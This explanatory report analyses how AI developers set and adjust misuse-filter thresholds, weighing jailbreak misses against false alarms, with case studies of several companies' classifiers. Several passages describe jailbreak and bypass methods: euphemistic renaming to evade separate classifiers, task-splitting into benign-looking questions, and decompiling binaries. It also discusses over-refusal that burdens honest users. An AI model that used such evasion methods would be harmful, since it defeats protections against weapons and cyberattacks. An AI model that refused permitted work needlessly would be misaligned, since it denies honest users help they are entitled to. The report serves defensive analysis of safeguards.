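A stricter cutoff meant to counter gaming also burdens honest users. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove, under broad assumptions about how hard it is for people to change what a classifier sees, that an institution can't use a stricter cutoff to improve its accuracy against gaming without making it harder for deserving people to be accepted. They argue that the best cutoff will usually lie between one that ignores gaming and one that counters it as fully as possible. For a safety filter, the loss from a false alarm should include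 the time harmless users spend rewording questions. A biologist who gets an answer on the third attempt has lost time, even though a log might record a success.

The rule from earlier sections also assumes a fixed base rate of harmful requests, but attackers may leave when a filter becomes stricter. If the developer then sees few attacks and loosens the filter, they may return. *Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compared decision theory with game theory for setting fraud detectors. Firms usually had lower costs with game theory, because decision theory often made the detector too strict or too loose when fraudsters could respond. Decision theory did at least as well when the two methods gave similar settings and both sides acted at once. The game-theoretic method also requires estimates of what each kind of user gains and loses, which are harder to get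 than the rate of fraud.

A developer with no such estimates can still use the simpler rule if it measures misses using testers who can retry and disguise their requests. The developer should also re-estimate the base rate after each change.

### Retraining or a lower threshold

When an attacker finds a new way to disguise harmful requests, the developer can lower the threshold or train the classifier to recognise the disguise. The better choice depends on how many harmless requests each option blocks for every additional harmful request it catches.

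Suppose the filter blocks 5,000 of 10 million harmless requests, and attackers find a new disguise that lowers the scores of 50 harmful requests to just above 0.1. If 2% of harmless requests also score above 0.1, lowering the threshold to 0.1 would block 195,000 more harmless requests, or 3,900 for each harmful request caught. Retraining the classifier on disguised examples might catch the same 50 with 10,000 extra false alarms, or 200 each. If a miss does 999 times as much damage as a false alarm, only retraining is worthwhile. If it does 5,000 times as much, lowering the threshold is also better than doing nothing, but retraining is still much better.

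Retraining the classifier works better than lowering the threshold when the developer knows the disguise and it makes harmful requests look like common harmless ones. Lowering the threshold is more useful when the developer doesn't know what the next disguise will be but expects disguised requests to still look a little suspicious to the classifier. It is also faster, because retraining requires examples and testing. Retraining can add false alarms of its own, and it may teach the classifier to recognise one technique without helping against the next.

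After a jailbreak, a developer can lower the threshold immediately, retrain the classifier, and then raise the threshold again if tests show that the new classifier works. The last step is easy to neglect. If the developer lowers the threshold after each jailbreak and never raises it again, the filter will keep getting stricter whether or not the danger has grown.

### A severity score for jailbreaks

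A developer that responds to every jailbreak the same way will overreact to minor ones or underreact to serious ones. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond their existing tools, and helps experts as well as novices |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
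| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The four scores add up to an initial level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 however easy it is to use, which is why finding Log4Shell today scores zero. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, nobody can fix the problem soon, or the jailbreak is worse when combined with others.

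Anthropic proposes to match its response to the severity. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it would begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. A developer could extend this to the threshold:

- For CJS-0 and CJS-1, it could leave the threshold alone and add the technique to its training examples.
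- For CJS-2, it could also retrain the classifier promptly.
- For CJS-3, it could lower the threshold for the affected tasks until the retrained classifier was ready.
- For CJS-4, it could send every request in the subject to a weaker model, or refuse them all, until it had a fix.

Before lowering the threshold, the developer should test whether a lower threshold stops the jailbreak. If disguised requests look completely harmless, a high severity score is a reason to restrict access or retrain instead, because lowering the threshold would mostly block honest users. The score also needs regular review, because a technique that one trusted researcher has kept confidential becomes much more dangerous when someone posts it online.

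Who assigns the score matters too. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies evaluate reported jailbreaks privately and have an incentive to play them down. The rule against lowering the initial level helps only if the developer set that level honestly. If a high score automatically tightened the filter, a developer would have even more reason to score low, because a tighter filter would lose it customers. Having an outside reviewer assign the score would reduce this problem.

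### From testers' effort to expected harm

A severity score ranks jailbreaks but doesn't estimate how much harm they will cause. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate that harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer and novices with less than $30,000 to spend.

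Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the stages of an attack. Hired testers then try to get answers to them with the safeguards on, and the developer records how many answers each tester gets and how long it takes. The developer tells testers when they would have been banned, instead of actually banning them, and adds time to their totals. The amount added depends on how long a separate team takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

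The developer next estimates how much this delay reduces harm. Let a be the number of attacks attempted each year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected annual harm is

aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards reduce p(t), the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time t, by making the same progress take longer. Suppose an attacker needs 60 days with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards takes another 30. The attacker now needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. If half of those willing to spend 60 days would give up before 90, the safeguards stop that half from reaching it. The developer estimates the expected harm with the protected model, subtracts the expected harm with no model, and releases the model only if the difference is below a fixed limit.

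Testing continues after release. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so responding within a month was fast enough. The deadline and inputs are illustrative, so the result isn't a forecast for any real model.

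A developer can also use this method to choose a threshold. Suppose testers need 30 days to get past the current filter and 60 days to get past a stricter one, and the model estimates that the stricter filter would reduce annual harm from $200 million to $120 million. If each false alarm costs $5, the change is worthwhile if it adds fewer than 16 million false alarms a year. This calculation reflects retries and account closures, unlike a miss rate from a fixed test set.

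Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. One of the weakest is that the number of attempted attacks stays the same. Righetti's estimates suggest that much of the danger comes from more people trying once an attack becomes easier. A widely shared jailbreak could lead more people to try, but the simulation assumes it doesn't. Another weak assumption is that AI affects the risk only by saving time, since a model might instead suggest a more destructive plan.

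The testers also have to be at least as capable as the attackers. The safety case requires them to be more skilled on average than individual novices, with similar resources and good pay for success, so it provides no assurance about a well-funded expert team. FAR.AI estimates that breaking the best-protected models costs more than $14,000, but even for novices, the cost could still fall within the $30,000 budget. If a developer chooses a cautious value for every uncertain input, the result may be a false warning that burdens users unnecessarily.

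The method works best when an attack takes weeks and requires many answers, because the developer has time to notice a jailbreak and respond. Clymer and colleagues accept that it is hard to use when a few answers can cause serious harm quickly, as could happen with some cyberattacks. Account closures and retraining may then come too late, so the developer has to rely much more on a strict threshold or on restricting who can use the model.

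## How have developers chosen their operating points?

Anthropic, which has published the most detail, caps false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set most of the classifiers they tested to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with a chatbot. A developer can set such a cap without stating how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. OpenAI mostly publishes how many difficult harmful cases its filters catch. Neither company's account of its filters gives the relative weight of misses and false alarms, so outsiders have to infer it from the error rates.

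### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains these classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents.

The 2025 version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, the classifiers would block about 38,000 more harmless requests.

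Attackers got past this version by exploiting the separation between the two classifiers. They could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer seemed harmless when classified without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the computation the system needs in two further steps. The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

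| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's exchange classifier roughly halved both kinds of error, which changing the threshold alone can't do. The improvement required 50% more computing.

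It is less clear that the final design improves on the one before it. The reduction in compute is much more certain than the gain in security. The final design refuses more live requests than either of the two middle designs, and its lower jailbreak rate is based on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. Even if it were no more robust than the design with separate classifiers, there would have been about a 12% chance of testers finding at most one. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

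Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of live requests, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The rest of the reported drop presumably came from a different threshold, better training or different traffic.

The table also shows a weakness of setting thresholds on a public dataset. The designs with separate classifiers and with one exchange classifier both had a cap of 0.1% on WildChat, but one refused nearly twice as many live requests as the other. The average also doesn't show whose requests are refused. At the same cap, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. WildChat is mostly everyday conversation, so a cap based on it does little to prevent refusals of biologists'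 harmless requests.

### Two stages need two thresholds

In the final design, a probe reads the main model's internal activity while the model writes each answer. The probe reuses calculations the model has already made, so it needs almost no extra computation. If its score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic tested the system on one month of live traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. A developer can use the same method to measure the false alarms from a new threshold before it affects users.

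To make the final decision, the system converts the probe's and classifier's scores to logits (the logarithm of the odds), then adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives an exchange 0.9 and the classifier gives it 0.2, their logits are 2.20 and −1.39, and the weighted sum is 0.58, which corresponds to a score of 0.64. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a low classifier score. Combining the scores helps because the probe's and classifier's mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

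The probe and the combined score each need a threshold, and a false positive has very different consequences at each. When a harmless exchange exceeds the probe's threshold, the developer pays for a second check, which the user usually doesn't notice. If the exchange also exceeds the combined score's threshold, the user gets a refusal. Only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated ended in a refusal.

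Suppose again that blocking a harmless request costs 1 and answering a harmful one costs 999, so the system should refuse above a 0.1% chance of harm. Let the second look cost 0.001, and let it catch 90% of the harmful requests it receives. Escalating a harmless request then costs 0.001 for the computing plus about 0.009 for the chance of a wrongful refusal. Escalating a harmful one saves 90% of 999, or about 899. The probe should therefore escalate when the chance of harm exceeds

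0.01 / (0.01 + 899) ≈ 0.001%

That is about 90 times stricter than the threshold for refusing. The penalties are invented, but the large gap doesn't depend on their exact values. It arises because a second look carries a much smaller penalty than a refusal.

The probe also has to be strict because the larger classifier only checks requests that the probe flags. If the probe catches 80% of harmful requests, the system can't catch more than 80%. If the classifier then catches 95% of those, the system catches 76% overall.

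Anthropic seems to have followed this reasoning, though without publishing how it weighed misses against false alarms. In the version with a small classifier and a larger one, Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks. False alarms did little harm at this stage because flagged traffic, about 10% of the total, only went on to the larger classifier. The larger classifier's false alarms could block harmless requests, so they set its threshold to meet the 0.1% cap on refusals.

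### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's main filter also has two stages, but the second stage sorts answers into categories instead of comparing a score with a threshold. First, a fast topic classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or computer security. If it does, a specially trained language model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, assigns the answer to a category in a written list of threats. The filter blocks the answer if that category is high-risk.

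Developers set the strictness of a filter like this mainly through its list of allowed and blocked content. OpenAI can block more by moving "troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment" from allowed to blocked, which changes the filter's scope, not its threshold. The reasoner still has an implicit threshold, which is how sure it must be before it puts a borderline answer in a blocked category. Nobody can read that threshold from the instructions, as was also the case with the language models that chose when to hand a decision to a person.

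The biology safeguards predate the cyber ones. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability, so it switched on the safeguards for that level. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported the detection rates of the whole two-stage filter on a deliberately difficult test set.

| | Biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
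| Checking the answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than those for either check alone, so a case presumably counts as caught if either check flags it. An attack that fools one check usually fools the other. If the two checks made independent mistakes, together they would catch about 99% of the biology cases and 95% of the security cases, but they fall well short of that, especially in security, where checking the prompt as well adds less than one percentage point.

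The card doesn't report the filter's false alarm rates alongside these rates. A filter that blocked every question about viruses would also score well in the biology column. The test set included borderline and artificial examples, so the rates don't show what share of real attacks gets through.

OpenAI also added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 for higher-risk uses. These work like Anthropic's probe, detecting signs that the model is about to write something harmful. When one fires, the user's screen stops updating while another check determines whether the content is harmful. A false alarm causes only a short pause, so OpenAI can set a much stricter threshold here than it could for blocking content. It also has to choose a new threshold for every model, because each model's internal activity is different.

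### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6

OpenAI's cyber safeguards have become stricter as its models have improved at hacking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability, the level below Critical. OpenAI built on the approach it had used for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

In July, the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that this would hinder harmless users, and let them retry blocked prompts on a less capable model. It said it was starting conservatively and would adjust the safeguards as it learned from real use.

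The tenfold figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI's word "potentially" allows for two explanations. The safeguards might have caught many more attacks, or they might have blocked ten times as many harmless requests while catching only a few more attacks.

In the same card, OpenAI argued that broad access to dual-use security skills does more good than harm, because its models were better at fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. This is compatible with a strict filter, since a subject can be beneficial on average and still contain requests worth blocking. OpenAI drew the line partly by how much the model did on its own. Users could have GPT-5.6 look for flaws in code, but the policy prohibited long, automated searches for flaws and chained attacks on other people's live systems.

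Stricter filters could still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The clearest evidence that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has a stricter operating point comes from biology, even though OpenAI raised the model's level only in computer security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio tested the safeguards with both requests that should be refused and ones that should be answered.

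| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

These pairs allow a rough estimate of how much damage a miss must do, relative to a false alarm, to justify stricter safeguards. Astra's safeguards refuse 16.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 3.7 points more of the harmless ones. If one in 1,000 requests like these is harmful, this change is an improvement only if a miss does more than about 220 times as much damage as a false alarm. If one in 100,000 is harmful, a miss must do more than about 22,000 times as much. Both ratios are well within the range that Righetti's estimates would justify for a model as dangerous as the one in his scenario.

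OpenAI may never have made this calculation. The test counted both refusals by the model and blocks by the filter, and it treated evasive answers as refusals. OpenAI's own tests of the model without its filters showed a similar pattern. Astra gave safe responses to 99.8% of the most dangerous biology prompts, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 2.2% of harmless ones, up from 1.1%. Across all subjects, though, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. The company tightened restrictions on biology while loosening them on other subjects, which matches the rule for cases where danger grows unevenly.

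In computer security, the standard safeguards almost entirely prevent the public from getting help with some subjects. On OpenAI's test of useful defensive work, Astra with standard access completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of a flaw, down from 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Vetted defenders get looser safeguards.

OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for accounts it considers higher-risk. Under this boundary, the model refuses most dual-use security requests it would normally answer. The rule supports this even if a missed harmful request would do the same damage whoever sent it. If a flagged account is 100 times as likely as an ordinary one to send a harmful request, evidence about 100 times weaker is enough to block a request from it. If the flags are inaccurate, however, the extra refusals will mostly affect honest security researchers.

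Three weeks after Astra, OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both as High rather than Critical for computer security and gave them the safeguards it had designed for GPT-5.6. OpenAI therefore matches the filter to each model's capability level rather than its release date. It also warned that some of Luna's better scores against jailbreaks might reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of every kind. Any filter's detection rate could similarly be inflated by a tendency to flag more of everything.

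### Google and xAI

Google arrived at a design much like Anthropic's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that pairing probes with prompted classifiers (general language models given written instructions) achieved the best accuracy while using little compute. Google has since used such probes to detect misuse of Gemini. The researchers found that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work well on unfamiliar text. Long inputs were a particular problem, so a threshold chosen on short messages may produce quite different error rates when someone pastes in a whole codebase.

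Google limited access to its most capable model before changing what the public could ask. On 30 September 2026, it said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were selected defenders in its Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) described their access as free of guardrails. Withholding the model in effect sets the public's threshold to zero, so that every request is blocked.

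The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the coverage of Google's safeguards separately from their resistance to jailbreaks, for both cyberattacks and weapons. This is useful because a filter can recognise nearly every plainly worded harmful request and still fail against disguised ones.

For a smaller model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports that unjustified refusals rose by 0.84 percentage points. The company had recently strengthened its protections against severe risks, but the rise may have nothing to do with a classifier, because the refusal test measures how the model itself answers borderline prompts. AI News reports that Google DeepMind also uses classifiers and probes on live biology requests, and searches its logs for subtler misuse that these tools miss.

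xAI, the developer of Grok, takes a different approach to reporting. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it tests how the model responds to malicious requests and jailbreaks, and separately assesses its dangerous abilities. Results like these describe the behaviour of the model or of the whole system. They can't show where a classifier's threshold lies, because a model that refuses more and a filter that blocks more produce the same improvement. FAR.AI's $58 attack on the later Grok 4.5 suggests that wherever xAI set its threshold, disguised requests could get under it cheaply.

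### Thresholds set by customers or by nobody

Commercial moderation services often leave the threshold to the customer. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), which tested safety classifiers in seven Southeast Asian languages and English, notes that these services often return a level instead of a probability, such as low, medium or high, or a whole number from 0 to 7. The customer decides which levels to block.

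A coarse scale limits which thresholds a customer can choose. If the levels are low, medium and high, a customer who wants to block some messages but not all can block either high alone or medium and high together. If medium covers fifty times as many harmless messages as high, the best threshold may lie within the medium level, where the customer can't set it. A scale from 0 to 7 offers seven cutoffs, but that is still far too coarse for the thresholds of 0.1% or less that catastrophic misuse seems to require.

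Google lets developers adjust some of Gemini's filters in each request. According to Future AGI, a vendor of tools for protecting AI systems, these filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5. The vendor advises companies to enforce their policy centrally, because otherwise any programmer who writes a call to the model can change the settings.

Letting customers set the threshold makes sense for insults or sexual content. The same message has very different consequences for a children's tutoring service and a crime writer, and each knows its own users better than Google does. The case is much weaker for biological weapons. A customer that loosens the filter benefits from fewer refusals, but strangers bear almost all the harm when the filter misses something, so the customer will prefer a threshold that is too lenient for everyone else. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by giving vetted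 customers a looser filter while keeping some blocks in place.

OpenAI also publishes open models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that classify text against a policy the user supplies. A company using them can also set the scope, because it can write its own definition of harmful content without training a classifier.

People who run an open guard model often use whatever threshold it comes with, commonly 0.5. Many of these models answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and taking the more probable word amounts to using 0.5, even if nobody chose that threshold deliberately. For a calibrated score, 0.5 is right only if a miss and a false alarm do equal damage. If a miss is nine times as bad, the right threshold is 0.1, and for the harms in the earlier examples it is far lower.

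Changing the default threshold won't fix a classifier that ranks requests badly. Tasawong and colleagues scored 20 models with a measure that covers every possible threshold. For general prompts, the average score was 5.7 points lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English. Because the measure doesn't depend on any one threshold, adjusting the threshold can't recover the lost accuracy for Burmese or Tamil speakers. A company that uses its English threshold everywhere will also get error rates it never chose in those languages.

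Some examples in the same study were "sensitive", meaning that people disagreed about whether they were harmful. The researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe, since the model could still respond carefully, but counted sensitive answers as harmful. A developer could reasonably use a stricter threshold for answers than for prompts too, because no later step can correct a harmful answer.

### Who tightened as capability rose?

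OpenAI tightened its thresholds most visibly. It blocked far more cyber activity with GPT-5.6, then added a stricter boundary for suspicious accounts with Astra. It also changed the range of activity it blocked, limited its strongest security tools to vetted users and extended its monitoring. So much changed at once that the published figures don't isolate the effect of a lower threshold.

Google's most visible response to Argon was to restrict access. That was a sensible first step if Google didn't yet trust its filters to handle the model, because a developer can open access gradually but can't take back a harmful answer.

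Through most of its classifier research, Anthropic improved the classifier while keeping the same cap on blocking harmless requests. It used a 0.1% limit on WildChat both for a system protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 and for one protecting the more capable Opus 4. Protection can grow as the classifier improves, but a fixed cap doesn't ensure that it keeps up with the model's capability. With Fable 5, Anthropic also chose to block more harmless requests.

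## What happened when Claude Fable 5's filters were tightened and then loosened?

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with stricter filters than it had put on any earlier model. It tightened them about three weeks later, then loosened them three times by November. This is the best-documented case of a developer both tightening and loosening its filters. The table sorts the steps by what Anthropic changed.

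| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview goes only to selected partners | No public access, equivalent to a threshold of zero |
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with a large safety margin in computer security and nearly all biology blocked | Low threshold in security, broad scope in biology |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a classifier retrained against a reported bypass | Retraining that also added false alarms |
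| 7 August | Anthropic rewrites the biology rules | Narrower scope and a retrained classifier |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 allows searches for flaws in source code | Narrower scope and a better classifier, with a wide safety margin |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests | Unclear from the block counts |

### From selected partners to everyone

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of security teams and companies that maintain critical software. On 9 June, it released the model's successor in two forms. Mythos 5, with the security filters removed, went to the same partners. Fable 5 was open to anyone and is the same model with filters for computer security, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When one of these filters flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered it and the user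 got a notice. Anthropic had also hidden a safeguard against using Fable 5 to train other AI models. It apologised within days, as Pearl (2026) reported in *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model*.

Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests that its earlier classifiers refused, because a session contains many requests. If a session has 20 requests and blocks are independent, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests, or about five times the earlier rate. The true share could be higher, since one session about a blocked subject can trigger the filter repeatedly. The average also includes both programmers who never saw a fallback and biologists who saw mostly fallbacks.

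In computer security, Anthropic made its classifiers strict by setting a low threshold with a large safety margin. In tests without any attempt at evasion, the classifiers blocked every offensive task. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make 400 attempts at a simple task and return to an earlier point whenever the filter blocked it. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

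The biology filters were strict because they covered a broad range of questions. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic widened them because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. For example, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy better than AI models built specifically for proteins. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

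Such an ability also makes answers more valuable to honest users, so the justification for the broad filter in June was probably that the classifier couldn't yet separate honest uses from harmful ones well enough. In the earlier virology example, too, a weak classifier made it best to block the whole subject.

### The bypass that Amazon reported

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government imposed export controls after learning of this, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone from 12 June to 1 July.

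Anthropic then checked whether the bypass had given the researchers anything they couldn't have got elsewhere. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Anthropic tested eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them could produce it, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. These particular answers therefore gave the researchers almost no additional capability.

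Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which had just proved able to find the same flaws. Blocking requests like those in the report therefore prevents almost no harm, so there is little benefit to offset the extra false alarms.

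The retraining makes more sense if the same technique would have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic said the report had exposed no ability unique to Fable 5, but a handful of examples can't rule one out. The company also worked on the fix with the government while the model was offline, and a somewhat too strict filter did less harm to users than having no Fable 5 at all. Still, this is the only step in the sequence that a political event seems to explain better than a change in the model's capabilities. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a July commentary by mtslive, described the launch safeguards as overactive and criticised Amazon's security team for escalating such a weak example.

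Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* provides the best outside measure of how much the July classifier hurt performance for users. On APEX-SWE, Mercor's test of software engineering, the relaunched model solved 54.8% of tasks at the first attempt, down from around 65% in June. Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%. The relaunched model's score is about halfway between the other two, as you would expect if about half the tasks had ended up with Opus 4.8. The real share may be smaller, because switching models partway through could spoil a task that either model would have finished alone. Scores on other professional work, such as Mercor's agentic services tasks, barely changed.

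If Mercor's tasks resemble real software projects, the relaunched filter removed about half of a programmer's gain from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.8, a loss that an average over all sessions would hide.

### The biology revision in August

Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution over several weeks, spelling out harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. By then, blocked biology questions were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so false alarms were also less of a problem for users than they had been in June.

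In testing, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Patients could ask about symptoms and laboratory results, students could ask about biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. The 85% figure is for all of Anthropic's products combined. Their users ask different questions, so the reduction could be much larger in one product than another.

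Anthropic illustrated the update with a diagram in which the classifier's boundary moves towards more harmful content. The company attributed the change to rules that cover fewer harmless uses and a classifier that had become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. It didn't say whether it had also changed the threshold, and raising the threshold would look the same in the diagram.

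It also didn't publish how the number of misses changed, saying only that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. That is too vague when one miss may outweigh very many false alarms. If an average miss costs $1 million and a student's slightly worse answer costs 10 cents, the figures used earlier, the update was worthwhile only if it let through fewer than one extra harmful request for every 10 million harmless ones it stopped flagging. If each false alarm costs $5, the limit is one in 200,000.

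These limits are probably too strict for this update. The $1 million is an average over all harmful requests, and an attacker would gain far less from an explanation of blood test results than from help with a virus. Most of the newly allowed questions seem harmless, so the update may well have been a clear improvement.

### A wider margin with fewer false alarms

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, is the clearest example of a developer tightening a filter because a model had become more capable. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic said it chose a wider safety margin because the model's cyber capability had grown. The underlying model, Mythos 5.1, wrote a working exploit in 98.0% of attempts on a set of Firefox flaws, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic still reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

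A stricter threshold can let through harmless requests that were previously blocked if the classifier has improved. Suppose the old classifier gave an ordinary debugging request a score of 0.3 and blocked everything above 0.25. If the new one gives the same request 0.1, the request gets through even with a stricter threshold of 0.2. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own, because they allow the most abuse.

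The system card also counts a blocked request as a false positive only if it is a use that the classifier "is not intended to block", which may leave out the harmless requests inside the safety margin. Anthropic also measured blocks on real work. It took a sample of security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of them than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as telling users of its programming tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the security filters. The comparison is with Fable 5's previous safeguards, so part of the 60% may just undo the false alarms that Anthropic had added in July.

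The evidence on misses is better for this step than for the biology revision. The classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's coverage test. That doesn't show whether harder examples would get through, but Anthropic also ran a revised version of its 400-attempt attacker against both models. According to the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the attacker succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5. This is good evidence that the classifier improved, since it raised fewer false alarms while resisting attacks about as well.

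Outside testers mostly failed too. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known flaws, and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split the task into questions that each looked defensive or educational. Four ended in a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. A lower threshold would be a poor defence against this approach, because Anthropic's policy allows each of the questions sent to Fable 5.1.

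### Source code and compiled programs

The most important change of scope in Fable 5.1 is that Anthropic now allows anyone to use the model to search source code for flaws, though it still blocks searches of compiled binaries. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary file that a computer can run.

Its reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the binary, so the form of the program is evidence about who is asking. Suppose attackers search binaries half the time and defenders 2% of the time. The odds that a search of a binary is harmful are then about 49 times the odds for a search of source code, so a developer could use the same threshold for both and still block searches of binaries while allowing searches of source code.

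The split is imperfect. Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, which includes much of what runs the internet, so for those programs the form of the request shows very little about whether the requester is an attacker or a defender. Some defenders have only a binary, for example when they check a product bought from another company. An attacker might also use a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code from a binary, to make a blocked request look like an allowed one.

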